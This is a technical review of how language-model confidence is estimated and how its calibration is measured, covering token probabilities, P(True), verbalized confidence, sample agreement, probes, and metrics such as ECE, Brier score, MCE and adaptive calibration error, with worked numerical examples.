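# Calibration of AI self-estimates: measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy, tempering confidence, and abstaining when it is low

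## How a language model's confidence is obtained and compared with its accuracy

A large language model is a program that computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by using these probabilities to choose one token after another. Its answers are similarly fluent whether they are right or wrong, so readers need something else to help them decide how far to rely on an answer. One option is the model's confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that represents its estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy.

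A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days for which she forecasts 20%, and so on for every other figure she uses. If it rains on only 50% of the 70% days, those forecasts are 20 points too high. A language model is similarly called overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so one dry day after a 70% forecast does not show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated, and measuring a language model's calibration requires many questions with known answers.

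Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, put the condition for perfect calibration as an equation:

P(answer is correct | confidence = q) = q, for every value of q.

Calibration is separate from a second requirement, that right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. A score can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Before testing for either, researchers must obtain a score from the model. The five established ways of doing this measure rather different things.

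### Five sources of confidence

The confidence estimate that needs the least extra computation comes from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which the model calculates as it writes. Suppose an answer has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product, 0.648, is the probability of that exact string. The product shrinks as answers get longer, even when a longer answer means the same as a short one. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual correction, which is to take the L-th root of the product for an answer of L tokens. In this example, the cube root of 0.648 is about 0.87. The method requires generating nothing beyond the answer itself, but it needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

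The probability of an answer's tokens measures how likely the model is to use that wording. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris" 50% of the time, "The capital is Paris" 30% of the time and "It's Paris" 15% of the time. All three make the same claim, and together they have 95% of the probability, but "Paris" alone scores only 0.5. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, distinguished uncertainty about how to express a claim from uncertainty about the claim itself. Adding up the probabilities of the paraphrases would correct the score. This is sometimes feasible for short answers, but a complex claim has too many paraphrases. A score averaged over tokens can also be too high. If the first token of an answer is wrong, the later ones may all be very probable given the first, so the average can be high even when the first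 token was improbable.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this trouble, because each option shrinks to a single letter and there is nothing to paraphrase. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that the largest of their models gave well-calibrated probabilities to lettered options across a wide range of tests. They then used the same format to get at free-form answers. The model first writes an answer. A second prompt shows the question together with this answer and asks whether the proposed answer is true or false. The probability that the model gives to the option "True" is the confidence, P(True). Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compute it from the logits, the raw scores of the two tokens before their conversion into probabilities:

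P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = logit of "True" − logit of "False".

A lead of 2 for "True" thus becomes a confidence of 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5.

P(True) needs one more pass through the model and token probabilities at only one position. Because only two tokens are possible answers, probability is no longer split among paraphrases, and P(True) measures confidence in the claim instead of the wording. But the model has to assess its own output, which proved harder than assessing options written by people. Kadavath and colleagues found that without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and close to 0.5 for typical answers. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, clearly on short-answer tasks and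 less so on long ones such as writing code.

A model can also write its confidence as text. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced this method, called verbalized confidence, by training GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on arithmetic problems. Each problem was paired with the model's own answer and a confidence label, which was the model's accuracy on problems of that kind. A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, and Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, obtained verbalized confidence by prompting alone. The simplest prompt asks for an answer and the model's confidence in it. Other prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning first, or for several guesses with a probability for each. Xiong and colleagues also gave the model its finished answer in a new session, reasoning that people notice others' mistakes more easily than their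 own.

Verbalized confidence works with any system that returns text and needs only a few extra tokens or one more turn. Its weakness is that the model generates the figure as text, like the rest of the response. Xiong and colleagues found that the stated values were mostly between 80% and 100% and tended to be multiples of five, which is how people talk about confidence. Wang and Zhang warn that such a number may reflect a learned style of communication, and that it changes with the wording of the prompt. Hedging words carry similar information but are harder to compare. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a second model to convert expressions such as "probably" or "might" into a score.

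Sample agreement leaves self-description aside. One puts the same question to the model M times, at a setting (the temperature) that lets the output vary, and counts the responses that match the answer under examination:

confidence = number of matching responses / M.

If seven of ten responses to a question about Australia's capital name Canberra, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne, the confidence in Canberra is 0.7. With free text, an auxiliary model usually groups the responses, treating two as the same answer if each implies the other. Semantic entropy summarises the same groups as −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of responses in group k. It is 0.80 in the Canberra case and 0 when all ten responses agree. Semantic entropy describes the question as a whole, and it must be converted to a scale from 0 to 1 before its calibration can be checked.

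Measuring agreement requires only the model's text output, but each repetition adds computation. Wang and Zhang used five responses per question, which limits the simple count to six possible values. The count measures how stable an answer is, so a model whose training text was full of a popular misconception may repeat it ten times out of ten and receive a confidence of 1. Terven and colleagues note that every method based on agreement can miss consistent errors of this kind. Xiong and colleagues tried a stricter variant, which puts a misleading hint in the prompt and tests whether the model keeps its answer.

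A probe estimates confidence from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer while processing text, rather than from its output. The probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activations mapped to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers train it on questions for which they already know whether the model answered correctly. They need access to the model's internals, but the trained probe takes little extra compute to run. It picks up whatever feature of the activations correlated with correctness on the training questions, which may be how hard a question is for anyone rather than something specific to the model.

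### Before the answer and after it

Kadavath and colleagues addressed this ambiguity with a related measure, P(IK), the probability that "I know", which the model produces as an additional output from the question alone. For each training question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They retrained the whole model along with the new output, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe, which would leave the model unchanged. To test whether P(IK) reflected more than a question's general difficulty, they compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's.

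P(IK) can be computed before the model answers, but token probability and P(True) can't, because they score a particular answer. A probe can be used before or after the model answers, depending on whether it reads the activations for the question or for the finished response. Verbalized confidence can also be obtained at either point. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to state in words how confident it was that it could answer a given question, but set the approach aside when early experiments brought no major gains. Agreement can be measured only after the model has produced answers, yet it reflects the question as much as any one answer.

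Confidence estimated before a model answers measures something different from confidence estimated afterwards. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that a given response is correct from the chance that the model, which chooses tokens randomly, will answer correctly on a fresh attempt. If a model gets a question right in 60% of attempts, the ideal confidence beforehand is 0.6. Afterwards, the response is either right or wrong, so a perfect judge would give it 1 or 0. The earlier estimate is useful for deciding whether to pass the question to a stronger model or how many attempts to make, while the later one helps in deciding whether to believe a particular answer. A high success rate does not always indicate knowledge, since a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will succeed about three times in four by picking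 at random. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to Owain Evans.

### Reliability diagrams, ranking and the Brier score

Confidences from any source can be plotted in a reliability diagram, which groups answers into bins by confidence (0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on) and plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Binned error measures summarize the distances from the diagonal in a single number. The measured accuracy depends on how the answers are graded. For free-form answers, Tian and colleagues, and later Wang and Zhang, had another language model decide whether a response matched the reference answer. A grader that is too strict will lower the measured accuracy and make the model look overconfident.

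Xiong and colleagues' diagrams for four models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show accuracy far below stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of newer, commercially available systems, reports that they were also overconfident on average. Their overconfidence was greater on hard tasks, but they were underconfident on the easiest ones. These two errors would partly cancel in a single average over a mixed set of questions.

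A reliability diagram does not directly show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure for that is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers have 0.8 and 0.5. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in four pairs, the same confidence in one and the lower confidence in one. Counting the tie as half, AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Average confidence is 0.72 and accuracy is 0.6, so the model is overconfident by 12 percentage points.

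Replacing all five confidences with 0.6, the model's accuracy, makes calibration perfect, because exactly 60% of the answers are correct. But every pair is now a tie, so AUROC falls to 0.5 and the confidences are useless for finding out which answers to check. Similarly, a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Tian and colleagues give the example of a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%, which has no calibration error. Halving the five original confidences instead preserves their order, so AUROC remains 0.75, but average confidence drops to 0.36 and the model becomes badly underconfident.

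The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The five original answers score (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.25)/5 = 0.22, with more than half of the total coming from the one wrong answer at 0.8. Their confidences are too high but informative, and they score better than the constant report of 0.6, which is perfectly calibrated but uninformative and scores 0.24. The halved confidences score 0.275.

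The Brier score also has a property that matters for anyone who wants to reward good estimates. Let p be the true chance that an answer is right and q the confidence that the model reports. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero only when q equals p, so no report does better on average than the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Binned calibration error lacks it, as the constant report shows. The second term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the report, which is why a perfectly calibrated model can still have a Brier score above zero, as Lin and colleagues remark. With p = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average Brier score of 0.21, and reporting 1 gives 0.30.

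Terven and colleagues point out that a lower Brier score does not prove better calibration, because it can come from better separation of right and wrong answers. The score also depends on whether confidence is compared with the model's success rate on each question or with the correctness of single responses. Yang and colleagues prove that the squared error against the success rate equals the expected Brier score against single responses, minus the variance of their correctness. For the question with a 60% success rate, a confidence of 0.6 has an error of 0 on the first measure and an expected error of 0.24 on the second, although no estimate made beforehand could be better.

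### How the sources compare

Tian and colleagues compared three of the sources on chat models from 2023. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had a binned calibration error of 0.140 with sample agreement, 0.164 with P(True) and 0.068 with verbalized confidence. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, reduced the verbalized error to 0.054. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the errors were 0.451, 0.470 and 0.389 in the same order, and asking for four guesses reduced the verbalized error to 0.203. Agreement was bound to do poorly on such questions, but the other two sources did poorly as well. For Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, agreement had a smaller error on science questions than verbalized confidence with a single guess, 0.216 against 0.265.

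They present the result as favoring verbalized confidence over the model's conditional probabilities. But they estimated those probabilities from ten sampled answers per question, because several of the models did not disclose token probabilities, and they estimated P(True) from samples too. Their tables therefore compare verbalized confidence with agreement among sampled answers, not with the probability of the answer's tokens. This may partly explain why other empirical work, cited by Shorinwa and colleagues, generally found token-based estimates better calibrated than verbalized ones. The training that turns a language model into a chat assistant also matters, because it affects the sources of confidence differently.

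Early results on ranking were weak. Xiong and colleagues report AUROC values of 0.522 for methods that use only text and 0.605 for methods with access to the model's probabilities. They rightly call the gap narrow, but both values are close to 0.5, the value expected from random guessing.

Trained estimators do better on questions like those they were trained on. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia questions. On LAMBADA, a test of completing passages of text, its AUROC was only 0.606 and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always reporting 50%. When the training data included LAMBADA, the AUROC rose to 0.853 and the Brier score fell to 0.108. Yang and colleagues judge that probes offer a good trade-off between computation and quality. On 500 mathematics problems, a probe's estimates of the success rate of the open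 model gpt-oss-20b had a mean squared error of 0.0216, compared with 0.0243 for a hypothetical estimator that judged one sampled response perfectly. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, the probe did slightly worse than the hypothetical estimator, with an error of 0.0373 against 0.0349.

Wang and Zhang ran the broadest recent comparison, testing 24 methods on four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5-mini, and on four sets of questions. No method was best in every case. Methods that compare several candidate answers were generally effective, and hybrids that combine different signals performed well under most conditions. One such hybrid, BSDetector, gives a weight of 0.7 to agreement between answers and 0.3 to the model's own verdict on its answer, which counts as 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect". All 24 methods use only text, so the comparison did not include token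 probabilities, P(True) computed from logits, or probes. For someone who sees only a model's text, combining agreement with self-assessment currently has the best support.

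## Expected calibration error: how it is computed and what it hides

A reliability diagram shows the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps into one number, which makes it easy to compare models in a table. The quantity that ECE approximates is

E[ |P(answer is correct | confidence = q) − q| ].

Expected calibration error measures the distance between each confidence q and the accuracy of all answers given at that confidence. It then averages these distances, weighting each by how often the model reports that confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

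Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that nobody can calculate this average from a finite test, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1. A test of 500 questions may include only one answer with a confidence of 0.873. That answer is either right or wrong, so the measured accuracy at 0.873 is either 1 or 0. Researchers therefore pool answers with similar confidences.

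They collect a confidence for each of the N answers, grade the answers and sort them into bins as for a reliability diagram, usually of equal width. For each bin b they calculate the accuracy, acc(b), and the average confidence, conf(b). Finally they weight the gap in each bin by the share of all answers that it holds, n_b/N, and add up the results:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

Empty bins add nothing.

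Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015) proposed ECE in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* for programs that predict whether an event will happen. In one of their simulations, a support vector machine classified 99% of cases correctly but had an ECE of 0.14, which shows why accuracy was not enough. They sorted forecasts into ten bins by the predicted probability of the event, so a forecast of 0.02 for something that didn't happen counted as a good one. Guo and colleagues adapted the measure to networks that choose among many classes. They used the probability of the chosen class as the confidence and checked whether that class was correct, as research on language models still does. With 15 bins, most of their image and text classifiers had an ECE between 4 and 10 percentage points.

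### Twenty answers worked through

Suppose a model answers twenty questions and reports only four different confidences.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 0.82 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.98 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | +0.38 |

Its average confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 14/20, or 0.70, so it is overconfident by 10 points overall.

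With five equal-width bins, the answers at 0.50 fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other fifteen all fall between 0.8 and 1. Those fifteen have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 12/15, or 0.80. The gap is 0.10 in both occupied bins, so

ECE = (5/20) × 0.10 + (15/20) × 0.10 = 0.10.

With ten bins, the result depends on where an answer at exactly 0.90 belongs. Guo and colleagues close each bin on the right, which puts 0.90 in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, together with the answers at 0.82. These ten answers have an average confidence of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.90. The answers at 0.98 now have a bin to themselves, with a gap of 0.38, and the answers at 0.50 still have a gap of 0.10. The calculation becomes

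ECE = (5/20) × 0.10 + (10/20) × 0.04 + (5/20) × 0.38 = 0.14.

The answers are the same, but the score is 40% higher. The five-bin score is lower because the bin from 0.8 to 1 contains errors in opposite directions. The model is underconfident by 0.18 at 0.82 and overconfident by 0.38 at 0.98. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) rewrites ECE in a form that makes the cause easy to see. Let Z be an answer's outcome (1 or 0) minus its confidence. Then

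ECE = Σ P(bin) × |average of Z within the bin|.

Expected calibration error takes the absolute value after averaging within each bin, so overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin offset each other. If the gap were computed separately for each of the three confidences in that bin, the average would be 0.22 instead of 0.10. If the model had got four of the five answers at 0.98 right instead of three, its overconfidence there would have been 0.18, exactly cancelling the underconfidence at 0.82.

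Narrower bins don't remove every kind of cancellation. A model that reports 0.90 for all its answers might get every history question right and only 80% of an equal number of law questions. Its ECE would be zero, although 0.90 is wrong for both subjects. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. After a correction that replaced each confidence with the accuracy previously observed in its bin, ECE fell 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. The average of the errors calculated separately for each class of object fell only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181.

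### Choosing the number of bins

Splitting a bin never lowers ECE, and raises it when errors that used to cancel end up in different bins. ECE is therefore smallest with a single bin, where it equals the difference between average confidence and accuracy. For the twenty answers, ECE is 0.10 with one bin or five, 0.14 with ten and 0.19 with fifteen. Fifteen bins separate all four confidence values, so narrower bins would not change the result. More bins also leave fewer answers in each, which makes each bin's measured accuracy less certain. Nixon and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance.

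How boundaries are treated can matter as much as the number of bins. If each of the ten bins includes its lower boundary instead of its upper one, the answers at 0.90 join those at 0.98, and ECE rises from 0.14 to 0.19. This matters for verbalized confidence because models often state round numbers that lie exactly on a boundary. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Most of the model's stated confidences fell on a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, and ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between ten and twenty bins.

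A difference of that size seldom matters for a model with a large error, but it can reverse the order of two models with similar errors. Nixon and colleagues ranked several correction methods for one image classifier using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 equal-width bins. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order every time. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) likewise found that the order of individual models depended on the version of ECE, though its main conclusions held for all versions. Broad patterns are therefore more reliable than small differences between models.

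Some researchers use the data to choose the number of bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. With equal-width bins, it would stop at five for the twenty answers. Six bins would separate the answers at 0.82, which are all correct, from those at 0.90 and 0.98, which are only 70% correct. ECESweep would therefore report an ECE of 0.10, and the cancellation would remain. That may be reasonable with so few answers, since the drop in accuracy could be chance, but the method would also hide a real drop.

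### Grading the answers

Computing ECE requires only a confidence for each answer and whether the answer was right. Both are easy to get from multiple-choice questions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) read the probabilities that two models gave to the letters A to D, rescaled them to add up to 1 and took the highest as the confidence. They graded each answer by comparing its letter with the answer key. The highest of four probabilities that add up to 1 can't be below 0.25, so the lowest two of ten equal-width bins are always empty.

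For other tasks, researchers must decide what counts as an answer. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, also calculated ECE for next-token prediction on ordinary text. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the original, so a sensible synonym was an error. For factual statements, they graded only the first token of a name, reasoning that a model that gets that token right will probably complete the name. ECE values from different tasks are hard to compare, even when the formula and the bins are the same.

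ECE is even harder to compute for free text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that most benchmarks already provide the data needed to compute ECE, but that confidence and correctness remain poorly defined for open-ended writing. A long response may contain ten claims, eight of them true, and marking the whole response right or wrong loses that detail. They also looked at the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, even though the reports cover many tests with clear right answers.

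Researchers can grade short free-text answers with another language model or by counting the words each answer shares with a reference answer. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that these graders often disagree, and that the choice of grader can make a method look better than it is. One method, which scores an answer by its least probable token, was among the best three in 12.5% of their comparisons when they averaged over several graders, and in 50% when they used the most favorable one. Those comparisons tested how well methods rank right answers above wrong ones, but ECE also depends on the grader's verdicts.

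The effect of grading errors on ECE can be calculated. Let a be the true accuracy in a bin, s the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer and t the chance that it rejects a wrong one. On average,

measured accuracy = s × a + (1 − t) × (1 − a).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the problem using a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, so s is 0.9 and t is 0.7. A true bin accuracy of 0.90 then appears as 0.84, and 0.60 appears as 0.66. In a large set of answers with the same proportions as the twenty, this judge's mistakes would reduce the ten-bin ECE from 0.14 to 0.10, making the model look better calibrated than it is.

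Grading errors can also make a well-calibrated model look worse. Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's verdicts on short trivia answers agreed with human grading for 97% of questions. If a grader reversed 3% of verdicts at random, answers given with 0.98 confidence that are correct 98% of the time would appear to be correct about 95% of the time. This would create a spurious calibration error of about 3 points, which is large compared with the ECE of a good model.

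If s and t are known, the equation can be solved for the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − (1 − t)) / (s + t − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates the two rates from a sample of responses that people have also graded. ECE would need the correction in every bin, and the judge's error rates may differ between bins. The division also magnifies errors. In the example the divisor is 0.6, so an error of 3 points in the measured accuracy becomes 5 points in the corrected accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that one shared correction can bias a comparison between two models if the judge makes different errors on each. It also notes that researchers routinely use judges' scores without correction.

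### When a low score is uninformative

Even with perfect grading and well-chosen bins, ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A model that reports 0.80 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, and so does a model that reports 0.70 and is right 80% of the time. Users of the first will trust too many wrong answers, while users of the second will check too many right ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore reports ECE alongside a signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. For the twenty answers, the signed gap is +0.10. Its size equals ECE when every bin errs in the same direction, as with five bins. With ten bins, ECE is 0.14, so at least one bin must err in the other direction, and it is the bin from 0.8 to 0.9.

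More seriously, a model can get an ECE of zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If the model in the example reported 0.70 for all twenty questions, its ECE would be zero for any number of bins, but its confidence would not distinguish the six wrong answers from the fourteen right ones. For this reason, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

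Real models come close to this case. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several sources of confidence on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. After recalibration, verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than a measure based on the models' behavior, which had an ECE of about 0.07. This was largely because verbalized confidence stayed near the overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten test conditions it never exceeded 0.50. Choosing by ECE alone would have meant rejecting the more useful signal, since the behavioral measure had the best Brier score and about twice the resolution, a squared measure of how much accuracy differs between bins.

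The same objection applies to a result from Zhu and colleagues, who tested Pythia, a family of eight open models of increasing size, on MMLU. All eight scored only slightly better than random guessing, but ECE fell steadily as the models grew, and the reported confidences moved into a lower and narrower range. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their own limits. That is possible, but ECE would also fall if the larger models gave nearly the same low confidence to every question, whether or not they could tell which of their answers were wrong.

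High accuracy produces low scores in a similar way. If a model always reports a confidence of 1, its ECE equals its error rate, as *Truth in Contrast* (2026) notes for a method that gives only all-or-nothing predictions. A model that is right 96% of the time and always reports 0.98 has an ECE of 0.02, far below the 0.14 of the twenty answers, yet its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Guo and colleagues noticed the link with accuracy in their results. Two of their datasets had an ECE below 1%, and the classifiers were wrong less than 3% of the time on both. Relative to the error rate, calibration on these two datasets was about as good as on the others.

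High confidence produces larger calibration errors when questions get harder. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, asked models to judge whether claims were true. The verbalized confidence of Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, had an ECE of 23.5 points on scientific claims. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the ECE was 39.4 points on claims that require combining several facts. An ECE measured on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will do on hard ones, and readers also need the model's accuracy to interpret it.

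### Root-mean-square and maximum error

Two variants use the same bins but give large gaps more influence. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √( Σ (n_b/N) × (acc(b) − conf(b))² ).

Maximum calibration error (MCE), which Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues proposed together with ECE, is the largest gap in any bin, however few answers that bin holds. RMS error is never smaller than ECE and never larger than MCE. For the twenty answers, with bins closed on the right, the three measures are:

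| Equal-width bins | ECE | RMS error | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

RMS error suits cases in which one large gap does more harm than several small ones. Nixon and colleagues recommend squared gaps, but their evidence is mixed. They checked how consistently different calibration measures ranked ten models trained on the same images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.60 for measures with squared gaps and 0.43 for measures with absolute gaps. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was 0.19 for squared gaps and 0.35 for absolute gaps. Absolute gaps also gave more stable rankings when the number of bins changed. Both variants have the problems described earlier, since errors cancel within a bin before the gap is squared, and a constant report of 0.70 still scores zero on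 the twenty answers.

Guo and colleagues suggest using maximum calibration error (MCE) for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters more than the average. MCE can reveal problems that ECE almost completely averages away. For a classifier of house numbers in street photographs, they measured an ECE of 0.44% but an MCE of 19.36%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. On a set of film reviews, rescaling the confidences reduced ECE from 6.7% to 2.6% but raised MCE from 27.9% to 44.8%.

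Some of that increase may be noise. Guo and colleagues also warn that MCE is very sensitive to the choice of bins and less suitable for small tests. The MCE of 0.38 for the twenty answers comes from only five of them, and it would have been 0.18 if one more of the answers at 0.98 had been correct. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports MCE for language models alongside ECE and the gap in each bin. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had an MCE of 0.22 but a gap of only 0.05 at the highest level of confidence, so MCE alone would not have shown that its most confident answers were fairly well calibrated.

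## Adaptive calibration error: bins with equal numbers of answers

Nixon and colleagues point out that the confidences of neural networks cluster near the top of the scale, so with equal-width bins, one or two bins usually determine most of the ECE while the others hold few answers or none. They proposed adaptive calibration error (ACE), which sets the bin boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. These bins, which they call ranges, are narrower where the model's confidences are closer together.

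To compute ACE, one sorts the predictions by confidence, cuts the sorted list into R ranges of equal size and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence. Nixon and colleagues wrote the measure for classifiers that give a probability to each of K classes, and they repeat the procedure for every class:

ACE = (1/KR) × Σₖ Σᵣ |acc(r, k) − conf(r, k)|.

Here conf(r, k) is the average probability that the classifier gives to class k in range r, and acc(r, k) is the share of items in that range that belong to class k.

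A language model that writes an answer and a confidence supplies only one probability per question. The only event to score is "the answer is correct", so the classes drop out:

ACE = (1/R) × Σᵣ |acc(r) − conf(r)|.

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, note that the same reduction works for any event recorded as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't. Since each range holds 1/R of the answers, the one-outcome form is the same as ECE with equal-count bins. Many papers report it as ECE with "equal-mass" or "equal-frequency" bins.

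The twenty answers from the previous section fall neatly into four ranges of five:

| Range | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

ACE = (0.10 + 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.38)/4 = 0.19.

With five equal-width bins, the ECE was only 0.10, because the upper three groups shared a bin and their errors partly cancelled. Errors can also cancel in bins with equal counts. With two ranges of ten answers each, the gaps are 0.04 and 0.24, and ACE falls to 0.14.

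### One name for different measures

The K-class and one-outcome forms can give very different values for the same model. Suppose a model answers four-option questions, always gives 0.97 to the option it chooses and 0.01 to each of the others, and is right 67% of the time. Its one-outcome ACE is 0.30. The K-class form also counts the rejected options. If the errors spread evenly, each rejected option is correct 11% of the time, which is 0.10 more than its stated probability. If the model also chooses each letter equally often and each class is divided into four ranges, each class has one gap of 0.30 and three of 0.10, so the K-class ACE is 0.15. With 100 options instead of four, the same overconfidence would produce a K-class ACE of at most 0.006.

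Nixon and colleagues recognised that tiny probabilities can shrink the score in this way, so their thresholded ACE leaves out every probability below a small cut-off, such as 0.01 or 0.001. In the four-option example, a cut-off of 0.02 would remove the rejected options and restore the 0.30. However, the remaining probabilities can cover too little of the confidence scale. On the MNIST training images, which the network had learned almost perfectly, the lowest bin often began at 0.99 or higher. When a language model gives a single confidence for each answer, no threshold is needed, because there are no unlikely classes to remove.

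*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses the name ACE for yet another measure, which averages the gaps over all non-empty bins with equal weight. With the ten equal-width bins of the previous section, the twenty answers would score (0.10 + 0.04 + 0.38)/3, or 0.17. ACE values from two papers are therefore not comparable until the reader has checked both formulas.

### Do equal counts give steadier rankings?

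The main evidence for equal-count bins comes from the experiment in which Nixon and colleagues ranked correction methods using different numbers of bins. Equal-count bins raised the average correlation between the rankings from 0.37 to 0.59, so the order of the methods depended less on the number of bins, though it still changed a good deal.

The benefit for language models may be smaller. Both figures are averages over two kinds of measure, those that score every class probability and those that score only the highest. The first kind had an average correlation of 0.60 across bin counts, while the second was less stable, at 0.36. Research on language models mostly uses a single confidence per answer, which corresponds to the second kind.

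Nixon and colleagues ranked ten models with different calibration measures, and their results instead favor equal-width bins. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between rankings was 0.51 for measures with equal-count bins and 0.58 for measures with equal-width bins. The correlation was also lower for equal-count bins on the other two datasets. But a stable ranking can still be consistently wrong, so finding out which bins are more accurate requires data for which the true calibration error is known.

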